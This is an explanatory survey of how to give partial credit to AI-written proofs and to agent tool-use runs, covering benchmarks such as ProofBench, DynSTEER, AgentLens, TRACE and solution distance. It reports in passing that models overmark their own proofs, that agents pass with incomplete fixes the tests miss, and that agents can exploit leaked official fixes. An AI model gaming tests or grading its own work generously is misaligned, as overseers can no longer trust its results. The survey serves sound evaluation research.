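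Problem 3 shows how hard it can be to define a complete answer. The task is to find the values of a probability p for which a certain inequality always holds. One system found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for two families of smaller values. Most values below 1/3 remained open, but all three referees recommended only minor revisions. The mathematicians who set the problem had not settled every value either, and their own proof covers values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Another system found the same counterexamples but built the rest of its argument on a false lemma, and all three referees rejected its proof despite the true results in it.

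Abouzaid and colleagues also report that the systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and rush through the difficult ones. A scheme that spread marks evenly over the steps would give such proofs too much credit. Checking the proofs takes experts a lot of effort, and Harvard FAS reported that one of the project's main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". After an earlier round in February 2026, OpenAI first thought its proof for one problem was likely correct, but later concluded that it was wrong.

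These results cover only systems that were publicly available in late May 2026. The project planned to test and grade a third batch of problems between August and October 2026.

### Where part marks go wrong

A marking scheme drafted from one solution tends to reward that solution's steps. Experts who reviewed the draft schemes for ProofBench complained about this. For one USEMO problem, the official scheme gave part marks according to how strong a bound the contestant had proved, by any method, while the model's scheme gave them for steps of the official solution. The drafts also often gave marks for merely stating a lemma.

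Chen's remedy is to write separate items for each approach and take the best total, without adding marks across approaches. This resembles scoring a chain against several references and has the same limits. For uncommon methods, the *Round 1 Grading Rubric* of the USAMTS, an American competition, tells graders to consider "how far or close the student is to a complete solution". The scheme is supposed to measure exactly that, so the grader has to use judgement. The same difficulty arises in *PACE* (2026) with open conjectures, which have no known solution to divide into steps, so it gives marks from 0 to 7 for the mathematical contribution instead.

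Giving credit for other methods also requires a capable grader. In ProofBench, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 when it was instructed to penalise every departure from the marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini became more accurate under the same instructions, perhaps because they were worse than o3 at telling a valid alternative from a bad argument.

Fluent writing can mislead graders too. *QEDBench*, a test of AI graders on university-level proofs, found that many gave high scores to polished proofs with serious logical mistakes. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which o3's marks changed most when it received the reference and the scheme, and found that 80% hid a fundamental error behind a sophisticated presentation. Even with both documents, ProofGrader sometimes rewarded a proof for having the sections and lemmas that the scheme suggested. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same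 documents, overmarked its own proofs by 1.4 marks on average. A reference solution can still make up for a weaker grader when the task is only to pass or fail a proof. In that setting, *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap models were as accurate as leading ones.

Generous part marks also change what people write. A post by vEnhance on Chen's blog describes contestants who give up on a problem and look for easy items on the marking scheme. Researchers have used ProofGrader's marks to train a small model, which gives that model the same incentive to collect easy marks.

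The marks are in order, but the gaps between them aren't equal. The difference between 6 and 7 may be a forgotten detail, while the difference between 2 and 5 is usually whether the attempt solves the problem. Averaging treats every mark as equal, so a model that fully proves two theorems out of ten and fails completely on the rest gets the same average, 1.4 marks, as a model that proves none but gets 2 marks on seven of them.

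Common measures of agreement, such as the average error and *quadratic weighted kappa*, also treat the gaps as equal. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes two graders who give marks i and j by (i − j)², then compares the total with what chance would produce. *Kendall's τ* avoids the problem because it depends only on whether two graders put pairs of proofs in the same order. It is 1 when the orders match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For o3 with both documents, the average τ within each problem was 0.50, compared with 0.44 without help. The documents nearly halved o3's average error but improved its ranking of the proofs much less.

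Small differences between marks are unreliable even when humans do the marking. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in correct solutions, designed to cost a chosen number of marks. Two expert markers gave the same mark on 58% of the 48 proofs and were within one mark on 85%. Their kappa of 0.76 was higher than any tested model's.

Ospanov and colleagues also built a grader that has a model defend each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each defence is, checking the more promising or less certain marks more often. The grader improved kappa by 26.4% over ProofGrader and reduced the grading error by 14%. These proofs all began as correct solutions, so they may not resemble attempts that started from a wrong idea.

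### Can a proof checker give part marks?

A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so its verdict doesn't depend on anyone's taste or on how fluently the proof is written. A whole proof either passes or fails, but Lean lets an author leave a gap with the placeholder `sorry` and checks everything around it.

In the example with primes, a model could prove divisibility by 8, state divisibility by 3 as a lemma with a gap in its proof, and derive the theorem from both. Lean would verify that this gap is the only one. This check is more exact than a human marker could be, and it gives no credit to an argument that only looks complete.

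Counting gaps would still be a poor way to give marks. A model could state the whole theorem as a lemma, leave the lemma's proof blank and derive the theorem from it in one line. Lean would report a single gap, although the model had proved nothing. An unproved lemma might also be false. Counting proved lemmas is no better, because a model could prove true but irrelevant statements, such as that every prime above 3 is odd. An evaluator could discard lemmas that the main proof never uses, but would still have to decide how many marks to deduct for the gap.

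To decide, an evaluator could borrow the idea of success potential and have a model try to fill the gap many times, with Lean checking each attempt. The share of successes would show how close the partial proof was to complete for that model, and no judge would have to read anything. If every attempt failed, though, the evaluator would not know whether the lemma was hard or false.

All this assumes that the attempt is written in Lean. Most proofs aren't, and Ma and colleagues chose to grade natural-language proofs partly because automatic translation into Lean is unreliable. The Lean labels in *LeanPRM* come close to formal part marks, since they show how far a natural-language solution got before its first unjustified step. However, a faulty translation can make these labels wrong.

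## What is the correct process when a model uses tools?

A proof depends only on the question and what the model has already written. An *agent* is a model that also acts through tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and sees what each tool returns before choosing its next action. A *trajectory* is the full record of an agent's run, including its reasoning, tool calls and their results. Evaluators would like to compare an agent's trajectory with a correct one, as they do with chains of thought, but a correct trajectory is much harder to define.

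Suppose a shop's checkout program crashes whenever a customer opens an empty basket. A function in `prices.py` works out the average price per item, so it divides by zero when there are no items. An agent could fix this in at least two ways.

| Route 1: fix the function | Route 2: fix the code that uses it |
|---|---|
| Search for the function named in the error message | Write a script that reproduces the crash |
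| Open `prices.py` | Run the script |
| Make the function return 0 for an empty basket | Open `checkout.py` |
| Run the tests | Make it skip the average for an empty basket |
| | Run the script again |
| | Run the tests |

Both routes stop the crash, but the only action they share is running the tests, so Route 2 is five edits away from Route 1. An agent that follows Route 1 but changes the wrong line of `prices.py` is only one edit away from Route 1, but its program still crashes.

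### Why a reference is hard to define

An evaluator could write out both routes as references, as some do for chains, but agents often have far too many valid routes to list because independent actions can come in any order. An agent that needs the weather in five cities can look them up in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 equally good orders. The evaluator still has to know which actions depend on which, since the agent on Route 2, for example, can't run its script before writing it.

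Each action also changes what the agent sees next. Once the agent on Route 2 has edited `checkout.py`, the crash is gone and Route 1's edit to `prices.py` is no longer needed. When chain B got the price of the pens wrong, an evaluator could put the wrong price into the reference and recompute the rest. But no formula gives the right next action for an agent that has departed from the reference, so the evaluator would have to solve the task again from the new state.

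Some actions are sensible even though they turn up nothing. An agent that looks in two wrong files before finding the bug in a third has taken two more steps than the shortest solution needs, but it couldn't have known that in advance. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents and found redundant steps about as often in successful runs (51%) as in failed ones (48%). Looking at files that no known solution needed was more common in failed runs (9.6%) than in successful ones (6.1%), but rare in both.

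Tool results also change over time. A flight search returns different prices from one day to the next, and a service may go down or change its input format. For these reasons, *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated environment instead of live services for its tool-use tests.

The evaluator may not be able to see why an agent acted, either. If a log contains only tool calls, it doesn't show whether the agent opened `prices.py` because of the error message or because it was opening every file in turn.

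### Matching one recorded path

The simplest approach is to record one correct set of tool calls for each task and measure how much of it the agent reproduces. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this for more than 5,000 requests, using 1,228 real tools for travel, finance, music and other everyday purposes. When the calls are independent, the reference is an unordered set, so all 120 orders of the weather lookups match it. When one call needs the output of another, the reference is an ordered chain.

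*Exact match* is the share of requests for which a model names exactly the tools in the reference. *Inclusion* is the share of the reference tools that it names, and *usage* measures whether it gave them the right inputs. If a model makes all five reference calls and one more, its inclusion is 1 but it fails exact match. He et al. treat such extra calls as redundant. In one of their examples, a model that only had to find information about an airport in Zurich also fetched a list of every airport code.

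To make these references for independent calls, a language model wrote a plan from a description of the task, and the request was then written to fit the plan. For dependent calls, people designed the sequence of tools. Because the references don't come from successful runs, they don't favour whichever models succeed, though they may favour the habits of the model that wrote the plans. He and colleagues also removed tools that did the same job as another, so that matching would give a clear result. This makes a single reference fairer on their benchmark than it would be for an agent that can choose between several flight searches. Models and people checked the references, but in one published example, the recorded output of a request for hotel reviews is an error message.

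Models still seem to have found other ways to reach the answer. On requests that hinted at what the user wanted instead of spelling it out, GPT-5 mini matched the reference exactly on 15.5% but answered 38.0% correctly, so at least 59% of its correct answers must have come from runs that didn't match the reference. For Claude 4, the figures were 44.5% and 51.7%, which puts the share at 14% or more. Not all of these runs were valid alternative routes, because a model can sometimes answer from memory, and the judge model may have marked some wrong answers as correct.

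*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that TRAJECT-Bench mainly has the model produce all its tool calls at once, with every tool described in the prompt. This avoids much of the difficulty because the model can't base its plan on what the tools return. The paper adapts the benchmark to agents that have to search for their tools and act one call at a time. This procedure leads to some trial and error before the right call, so counting every extra call as a fault would make little sense.

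Suppose an agent takes Route 2 but writes the condition incorrectly, so the program skips the average for baskets with one item as well as empty ones. The script runs without crashing and the agent's tests pass, but a hidden test with a one-item basket fails. The route is sound and the error needs only a small fix, but if Route 1 is the only reference, the run matches just one action out of four.

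### Requiring milestones instead of a path

Shi and colleagues object that most evaluators of trajectories rely on a single path and so penalize legitimate exploration. Their own system, DynSTEER, tries to list only the *milestones* that every successful run has to reach. It does this before the agent starts:

1. A language model writes about six plans for the task. Each plan lists the operations it considers unavoidable and says which must come before which.
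2. A program discards any plan that names a tool that doesn't exist or puts its operations in a circular order.
3. A milestone stays if it appears in more than half of the remaining plans, and the same rule applies to constraints on the order.

During the run, the agent can reach a milestone only after reaching all its prerequisites. DynSTEER then scores the actions that led to the milestone on qualities such as progress, efficiency and safety. It uses simple rules where the run looks sound and judge models where it looks weak or uncertain.

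The result for our failed run depends on the plans. If three of the six fix the function and three fix the code that uses it, neither edit gets a majority, so running the tests is the only milestone. The agent on Route 2 then gets credit for everything required. If four plans fix the function, the edit to `prices.py` becomes required. The agent on Route 2 never makes that edit, and if the tests have to come after it, running them gets no credit either. DynSTEER can also recommend stopping a run that makes no progress towards a milestone for 16 observations, so it might recommend stopping this one.

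Like TRAJECT-Bench, DynSTEER needs no successful runs. But one model, Qwen3-Max, generated all the plans in these experiments, so a vote between them can't correct errors they all share. Qwen3-Max was also the judge and one of the four agents tested.

Shi and colleagues compared DynSTEER's milestones with graphs that experts drew for ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders. The experts' graphs contained 84% of the operations that DynSTEER required, and DynSTEER found 82% of the operations in the experts' graphs. About one in six of the operations DynSTEER required was therefore missing from the experts' graphs, and a sound run that skipped one of these could lose credit.

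In one ToolSandbox run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made four faulty calls before it found the right tool and set the reminder it was asked to set. An evaluator that checked only whether the run reached the required milestones gave it full marks. DynSTEER scored one stage 0.897 and the next 0.272, which was low enough to trigger its rule for stopping runs that can't be saved. The low score may fairly describe the clumsy work, but the run succeeded.

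The main evidence for DynSTEER is that its scores separate four models more clearly than a single score for the whole trajectory does, but a wider spread doesn't make the scores more accurate. When Shi and colleagues turned off early stopping in a test on 100 of the tasks, about four fifths of the improvement disappeared.

### Merging successful runs into a tree

AgentLens, the system built by Sahoo and colleagues, takes its reference from what successful agents did. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software where hidden tests decide whether a fix works. For each task, they merged five successful runs into a *prefix tree*, a diagram in which runs that begin alike share a trunk and split into branches where they differ. The procedure is as follows:

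1. Enter the actions of one successful run as a single path.
2. Follow the next run along that path for as long as its actions match.
3. At the first action that doesn't match, start a new branch for the rest of the run.
4. Repeat with the remaining runs, leaving out the run that is to be scored.

Two actions match if, for example, they concern the same function, the lines they read or edit overlap by at least 30%, or they are search commands with similar wording. Routes 1 and 2 would split at the beginning. A run that opened `prices.py` as in Route 1 and then fixed `checkout.py` would share Route 1's first two actions before branching off. Five lookups can be made in 120 different orders, which is still a problem because five runs can show at most five of them.

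Fixed rules also label each action as exploration, implementation (editing the code), verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and planning). The labels depend on context, so reading a file counts as exploration unless the agent has already edited that file, in which case it counts as verification.

AgentLens combines four signals into a score out of 100. The table lists the weights and the values from the paper's examples of orderly and chaotic work.

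| Signal | What it measures | Weight | Orderly | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | Match with the closest path, taking account of order | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Set coverage | Share of all the actions in the tree that the run matches | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Coherence | Forward progress without going back or blindly retrying | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Temporal profile | Whether each third of the run has a similar mix of labels to the tree | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.38 |

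The orderly run's alignment is 0.86 because it matches all six actions on the path in order (recall 1), but only six of its own eight actions match anything (precision 0.75), and the harmonic mean of the two is 0.86. Coherence is

forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

The chaotic run makes six forward moves and two backward ones, with four blind retries in twelve moves, so it gets 0.75 × 0.67, or about 0.5. The temporal profile is 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the run and the tree over the three thirds. (The paper prints 0.92 for the orderly run, but the divergences it lists, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, give 0.98.)

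If one run had all the orderly values, its score would be

0.20 × 86 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.30 × 100 + 0.35 × 98 = 93.5

and a run with all the chaotic values would score about 37.

Each valid route added to the tree lowers the coverage of an agent that perfectly follows a different one. A tree made from Routes 1 and 2 contains ten actions, so an agent that follows Route 1 perfectly covers only 40% of it. The tree for one bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code, has 276 actions, so an eight-action fix by Claude Opus 4.6 could cover at most 3% of them. Coherence and the temporal profile don't depend on matching particular actions, so an orderly run that has nothing in common with the tree can still get up to 65 points.

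### Passes reached by luck

Of the 60 tasks, 47 had enough successful runs to build a tree. Sahoo and colleagues classified 20.2% of the 1,136 successful runs on these tasks as Ideal, 69.1% as Solid and 10.7% as Lucky. The categories come from a related score that measures coverage on the closest path only and adds 10 points if the run passed. A successful run is Lucky if it scores below 47. The Lucky share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

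There were 122 Lucky runs. In 42 of them the agent kept trying until something worked, and another 41 produced incomplete fixes that the tests didn't catch. Nineteen were short runs without any checking, and five explored far more than necessary. The other 15 were valid but unusual solutions. Sahoo and colleagues accept that these got low scores partly because the tree was incomplete. Without these 15, the Lucky share is 9.4%.

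"Lucky" is too strong a word for some of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 unchecked fixes, and a strong model can get an easy fix right without testing it. A fix is lucky only if the same approach usually fails, and the score doesn't measure how often it fails.

The task with the most Lucky runs was to fix a bug in the Python library requests. Sahoo and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex each had a successful run with no edit to the library's source code. An agent can't fix the bug without changing that code, so either the analysis missed an edit or the tests can pass without a fix.

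The closest evidence of how AgentLens would score a failed run that took a new but sound route comes from a successful run on a bug in Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it by changing the order in which Sphinx applies its filters, and checked the result. The run matched only 11.3% of the reference and scored 37, including 10 points for passing. If the same run had failed a hidden test, it would have scored 27. AgentLens labels failures below 40 as "Off-track", so the run would have received that label despite being a near miss.

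Of the failed runs, 54.9% scored at least 40. Sahoo and colleagues take this to mean roughly half of failures could be recovered, but they didn't test whether an agent could complete the task from that point.

### How much the tree depends on who built it

About 53% of the successful runs took an orderly but atypical route that matched the tree only partly. Five successful runs are too few to cover the valid ways of fixing a typical bug, so it matters which five go into the tree.

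To test how much a model's own runs affect its score, Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the trees without any runs from the model being scored. Seven of the eight models scored lower, by up to 3.8 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost first place to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rest of the ranking changed little. In a small study of one task, the choice of runs accounted for 64% of the variation in how well the score separated successes from failures, and the order in which the runs were merged accounted for the other 36%.

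Poor habits can also get into the reference. On 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one of the successful runs available for building the tree was Lucky. Rebuilding the trees without these runs raised the Lucky share from 8.3% to 9.2%. The effect is small, but if most successful models skip the tests, skipping them will count as normal in a tree built from their runs.

A bigger limitation is that AgentLens needs successful runs of each task. It excluded thirteen tasks because they had too few, and it can't score attempts at a task that no model has solved, which is where partial credit would be most useful.

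A simpler method, which compares a run with each successful run separately and keeps the best match, separated successes from failures slightly better than the tree did. It ranked a random success above a random failure 80.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for AgentLens. But the tree shows where a run departs from the known solutions. For one bug in the astronomy library astropy, the tree splits at the eighth action into two valid kinds of fix, and AgentLens flags a run that edits a third file there. The tree can't show whether that edit is a mistake or a third kind of fix.

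Sahoo and colleagues had five software engineers and two language models label 200 actions, and the labellers agreed on 96% of them (Fleiss' κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.933). The rules matched the consensus label 93.8% of the time. These figures cover only the labels for single actions, so they don't validate the quality score, whose weights were chosen to separate successes from failures in 278 earlier runs.

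### Judging each action on the evidence so far

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, do without a reference path. Their system, TRACE, keeps an *evidence bank*, to which it adds the tool, the inputs and the result after every action. A judge model then uses the bank to assess three things:

- **Hallucination:** whether the agent's reasoning at each step is supported by the evidence collected before it.
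- **Efficiency:** the share of the collected evidence that was needed for the final answer.
- **Adaptivity:** whether the agent tries something else after a tool turns out to be unavailable.

Most of the tests used questions about images, but the idea also applies to the checkout bug. Route 1 and Route 2 can both get full marks, since each action follows from what the agent has seen and contributes to the fix. If the judge considers the second run of the script unnecessary, Route 2's efficiency falls to 5/6.

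TRACE handles changes in the order of tool calls well. Kim and colleagues tested it on correct trajectories that differed only in that order, so all of them should have scored 100 for efficiency. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE gave them 98.7 on average. An earlier method, which checks whether each state of the run is consistent with the one before, gave them 77.3.

The evidence bank also helped judges find faults. GPT-4.1 judged efficiency correctly 81% of the time when it just read the whole trajectory, and 94% of the time with TRACE. For hallucinations, its accuracy rose only from 94.4% to 95.4%. A language model had planted these faults in correct trajectories, and planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. A human annotator checked samples of the test data and agreed with the models' checks 98.79% of the time. This shows that the test data were sound, but the annotator's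 check didn't measure whether people would agree with TRACE's scores for real runs.

TRACE uses no successful runs, so its scores don't depend on which models succeeded, but they do depend on the judge. Of the four judges that scored Llama-3.3-70B's efficiency as an agent, Claude gave it 0.88 and o3-mini gave it 0.71. TRACE also needs the agent's written reasoning. One of the two datasets contained only tool calls, so Kim and colleagues could test only efficiency on it. Correct knowledge can also count as a hallucination if the agent recalls it instead of getting it from a tool.

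TRACE would score our failed run on Route 2 almost the same as a successful run, because its actions are grounded in the evidence and none is wasted. It wouldn't lose points for ignoring `prices.py`. But a good TRACE score doesn't mean that a run came close. Mistral-7B got almost every question wrong, yet its failed runs had an average efficiency of 95%, the highest of the nine models, and almost no hallucinations. According to Kim and colleagues, it avoided hallucinating by stopping when it decided that it couldn't continue.

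Efficiency is also hard to interpret when the answer is wrong, because the judge has to decide which evidence was necessary for that answer. An agent that found the right evidence and then ignored it could lose marks for finding it.

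## Can distance be measured from the state of the work instead of the path?

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose between routes can look only at what the agent has produced. In the checkout bug, Route 1 and Route 2 each end in a few changed lines of code. The evaluator can compare the agent's lines with those of a fix that passes the tests, regardless of which files the agent opened.

### Distance from a known fix

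Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, define a *solution distance* for coding agents. They treat a patch, meaning a set of changes to a program, as a set of *features*. Each feature is one line that the patch adds or deletes, together with the name of its file, so replacing a line makes two features. If τ(P) is the set of features in a correct patch P, and d(t) is the set of features in the agent's changes at time t, the distance is

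D(t) = min over known correct patches P of (1 − |d(t) ∩ τ(P)| / |τ(P)|)

The fraction is the share of the correct patch already in the agent's code, and the minimum selects the patch the agent has come closest to completing. D is 1 before the agent edits anything and 0 once its code contains every feature of some correct patch.

Suppose a correct fix for the checkout bug deletes two lines and adds four, for a total of six features. The table shows an agent that writes most of this fix, undoes part of it and then finishes.

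| What the agent does | Features present | Distance | Best so far | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Makes four of the changes | 4 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Undoes two of them | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Restores one | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Completes the fix | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Backtracking* is the current distance minus the smallest distance the agent has reached so far. In the third row, the distance of 0.67 consists of 0.33 that the agent never covered and 0.33 that it covered and then lost. In the fourth row, the agent is making progress again, but backtracking stays above zero until the agent regains everything it lost.

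Averaged over many runs, distance still equals best-so-far distance plus backtracking. Gupta and colleagues also break down the average best-so-far distance. For every level θ between 0 and 1, they compute the share of runs that have not yet come within θ of a solution. Averaging that share over all levels gives the average best-so-far distance.

This breakdown matters because an average curve can be misleading. Suppose ten agents each fix a bug with a single edit, the first a tenth of the way through its run, the second after two tenths, and so on. The average distance falls steadily and is 0.5 at the midpoint because five of the ten have made the fix, although no agent is ever half finished.

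### Where the known fixes came from

The study covers 153,990 trajectories from 38 models on four benchmarks. The distance can be measured on three of the benchmarks, which account for about 139,000 trajectories. The fourth, Terminal-Bench 2, has no reference patches.

Most of the references came from the agents' own successful attempts. On SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-Bench Pro, 21 models attempted each task five times, for a total of 105 attempts per task. Gupta and colleagues collected the final patch from every attempt that passed the tests and merged patches that were nearly identical. This gave them references for 474 of the 500 Verified tasks, with about 82 successful runs per task, and for 562 of the 731 Pro tasks, with about 60. For the remaining tasks, which no run had solved, they used the benchmark's own patch.

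About 31% of the raw features came from files unrelated to the fix, such as bug-reproduction scripts. To remove them, Gupta and colleagues kept a feature only if its file existed at the start, was in the benchmark's patch, or appeared in at least 30% of runs.

They then replayed each agent's edits on a copy of the files to find the distance after every edit. The replay doesn't execute scripts, so it misses changes that an agent made by running one. For successful runs, they filled in the missing lines from the final patch. They don't mention doing this for failed runs, so some of those may look farther from a fix than they were.

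### Same pass rate, different paths to it

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 80.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their average backtracking peaked at 0.014 for Opus and 0.047 for Gemini. Even an average as small as 0.047 could mean that nearly 5% of runs had undone a complete fix at that moment while the rest had undone nothing. Opus's average distance fell sharply about halfway through its successful runs, and Gemini's fell more slowly.

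Gupta and colleagues also counted how often single edits increased the distance. Among edits that changed the distance, the share that increased it was 14.2% for Gemini, 9.4% for Opus and 1.3% for GPT-5.4, which solved 80.2% of the tasks. The rate of such backtracking is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks a model solves.

The share also depends heavily on the tasks, so a rate from one benchmark is not a fixed trait of the model. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini's share dropped to 1.7%, and every model's was below 6%. On Deep-SWE, a newer benchmark that needs still larger repairs, the shares for all 17 models tested were between 0.2% and 2.0%. Gupta and colleagues explain that many SWE-Bench Verified fixes are only a few lines long, so one command can undo the whole fix, while longer repairs spread over several files.

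Some backtracking is plainly harmful. Gemini 3 Flash was fixing a bug in Django, a tool for building websites, and its first edit exactly matched a patch shared by 22 successful runs. Its next edit replaced that patch with a more complicated condition, and the two had only one of 12 features in common. The run failed with a final distance of 0.9 and a best distance of 0, which is almost the largest possible gap between the two measures.

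In another case, backtracking was good engineering. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed a bug in astropy early in its run, then removed the fix to see how the original code behaved. This led it to a second, unrelated bug in the same file. It repaired that one too, restored the first fix and passed. Its distance went from 1 to 0, back to 1, then to 0.5 and 0. The second repair wasn't part of the task, so the measure counts the detour as lost progress.

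For failed runs, the final distance is that of the code after the agent's last edit. Opus 4.6's failed runs level off at a high average distance, well above that of its successful runs. Part of this gap comes from how Gupta and colleagues define the distance, so the gap alone doesn't show that most of the failures were far from a solution.

### Why a small distance can mislead, and a large one too

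Every successful run ends at a distance of 0 because Gupta and colleagues include the run's own final patch among its references. When they left it out, some successful runs ended at a positive distance because no other run had produced closely matching text. A failed run's patch is not among its references, so if an agent finds a new way to fix the checkout bug but gets one character wrong, its distance could be close to 1.

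This problem is worst on tasks that no model has solved, where a sound attempt has only one reference patch to match. Solution distance can score attempts at these tasks, which AgentLens cannot, but as with chains, the scores are hard to compare with those on tasks that have more references.

The comparison is also purely textual. For an ordinary list, `if not items` and `if len(items) == 0` do the same thing but count as different features. A missing colon can stop a Python program from running, yet the distance is only 0.17 because five of the six features are in place.

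Short fixes make the scale very coarse. The official astropy fix replaces one line, so it has two features, the deletion and the addition. An agent that deletes the right line and writes nonsense in its place matches one of the two and scores 0.5. On such a task, a score of 0.5 may mean only that the agent found where the bug was.

Solution distance ignores extra edits, so an agent could reproduce the whole checkout fix, break the login page and still be at distance 0. Gupta and colleagues considered a symmetric alternative, the Jaccard distance, which also penalises features that the reference lacks. An agent that made all six correct changes and added six lines of comments would be at distance 0.5 by that measure. They rejected it because harmless additions are common and hard to filter out, and they rely on the tests to catch harmful ones. Because solution distance is asymmetric, it is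 not a metric.

A small distance also doesn't show that the agent worked out the fix itself. The public version of SWE-Bench Pro accidentally included later versions of each program, so an agent could look up the official fix. When Gupta and colleagues removed those versions, Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 57.5% to 50.6%.

Even so, the measure handles one case much better than a comparison of paths. The failed run on Route 2 in the previous section got one condition wrong and matched only one action on Route 1. If another agent had fixed `checkout.py` in the same words and the patch had six features, the failed run would be missing only one of them, the correct condition, and its distance would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

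### Counting subgoals

Many tasks don't end in a patch, so evaluators list conditions that the work should meet and count how many it does. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced an early version of this for language-model agents, called the *progress rate*:

r(t) = max over all states s up to time t of (subgoals met in s / total number of subgoals)

One of their household tasks is to put a clean egg in the microwave. It has four subgoals: opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave. GPT-4's progress rate rose to 0.25 when it opened the fridge. For tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, they replaced the subgoal count with a score for how similar the current table is to the finished one.

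The progress rate never falls, because the formula keeps the highest value reached. It corresponds to Gupta and colleagues' best-so-far distance without the backtracking term. An agent that completes three quarters of a spreadsheet and then deletes it still scores 0.75.

Weighting the subgoals equally is also a convention, so opening a fridge counts as much as cleaning the egg. A rate of 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance of finishing. The subgoals have to be necessary, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues edited about 5% of the problems until each had a single sequence of subgoals, though the agent could still take detours between subgoals.

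Four people who created the benchmark checked the measure by rating 60 trajectories for each of eight tasks, without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the automatic scores on every task. However, because they created the benchmark, they may have shared an idea of progress that other people wouldn't.

They argued that the progress rate distinguishes weak models better than the success rate does. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b succeeded on 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks but had progress rates of 18.9% and 24.6%. This advantage depends on the task. In a simulated online shop, the progress rate separated GPT-4 and Llama2-13b less than the success rate did, because even a poor attempt earned most of the credit. GPT-4 succeeded 39.0% of the time and Llama2-13b 10.8%, but their progress rates were 76.5% and 63.5%.

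A gap between progress and success can also reveal a specific fault. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate on tool-use tasks than the smaller CodeLlama model but succeeded less often, because it frequently failed to issue the command that declares a task finished.

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) extends the progress rate to conversations between an agent and a user. A judge model checks whether the agent has met each written grading note, which can cover tool calls and replies as well as the state of the work. The paper also introduces *MaxProgressRate@k*, the agent's highest final progress across k attempts, which extra attempts can raise but not lower. If an agent meets one, two and three of four notes in three attempts, it scores 0.75, the same as an agent that meets three every time.

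### Checklists grounded in the task

Writing subgoals by hand for every task is slow. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, have a language model write them under fixed rules. Their method, released in August 2026, works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the task's instructions and its official test program, and writes a checklist. It sees no reference solution and no attempt at the task.
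2. Every item must quote the instructions word for word. A program rejects items whose quotation doesn't appear there or that refer to a test that doesn't exist.
3. GPT-5.4-mini reads the log of an agent's run and marks each item YES, NO or ABSTAIN. It may rely on tool outputs and file contents but not on the agent's own claims.
4. The score is the number of YES verdicts divided by the number of YES and NO verdicts.

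This produced 713 items, typically eight per task, for 87 tasks in SkillsBench, a set of tool-use problems from eight fields. Existing tests covered 82% of the items.

ABSTAIN means that the log doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. A run with three YES verdicts, one NO and four abstentions scores 0.75, although half of the checklist is undecided. A run with one YES and seven abstentions scores 1. Qin and colleagues therefore report the share of decided items alongside the score. Counting every abstention as NO would have separated successful from failed runs more clearly, but they rejected this because missing evidence doesn't show failure.

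They also calculate a version of the score that adds the official result as one more item, so a failed run can't get full marks. In one run, the log supported all nine items, but the official test rejected the file the agent had saved, so the score fell from 1 to 9/10.

Without the official result, the checklist ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 68.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% for a single overall mark from the same judge. On runs that both methods had scored, Qin and colleagues estimated the difference at 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 11.8, so the advantage is likely but not certain. The test also doesn't measure how well the checklist ranks failed runs against each other.

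The comparison with human judgement is more relevant. Five annotators assessed 96 runs from 12 tasks without seeing the official results. When they preferred one run of a task to another, the checklist agreed with them 73.0% of the time and the overall mark 61.3%. The checklist's correlation with their ratings of progress was only 0.38, though the overall mark's was lower still, at 0.22.

The ratings were a weak standard. Agreement between annotators was only moderate (Krippendorff's α was 0.466, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Annotators gave successful runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 and failed runs 7.88. People who read only the log often couldn't tell that the final product was wrong.

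The verdicts are repeatable if the judge stays the same. Three passes over 116 runs gave an α of 0.905. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the original judge, its scores correlated at only 0.615 with the original scores. For items marked YES, Qin and colleagues also replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its verdict to NO or ABSTAIN in 78% of cases and kept YES in the rest.

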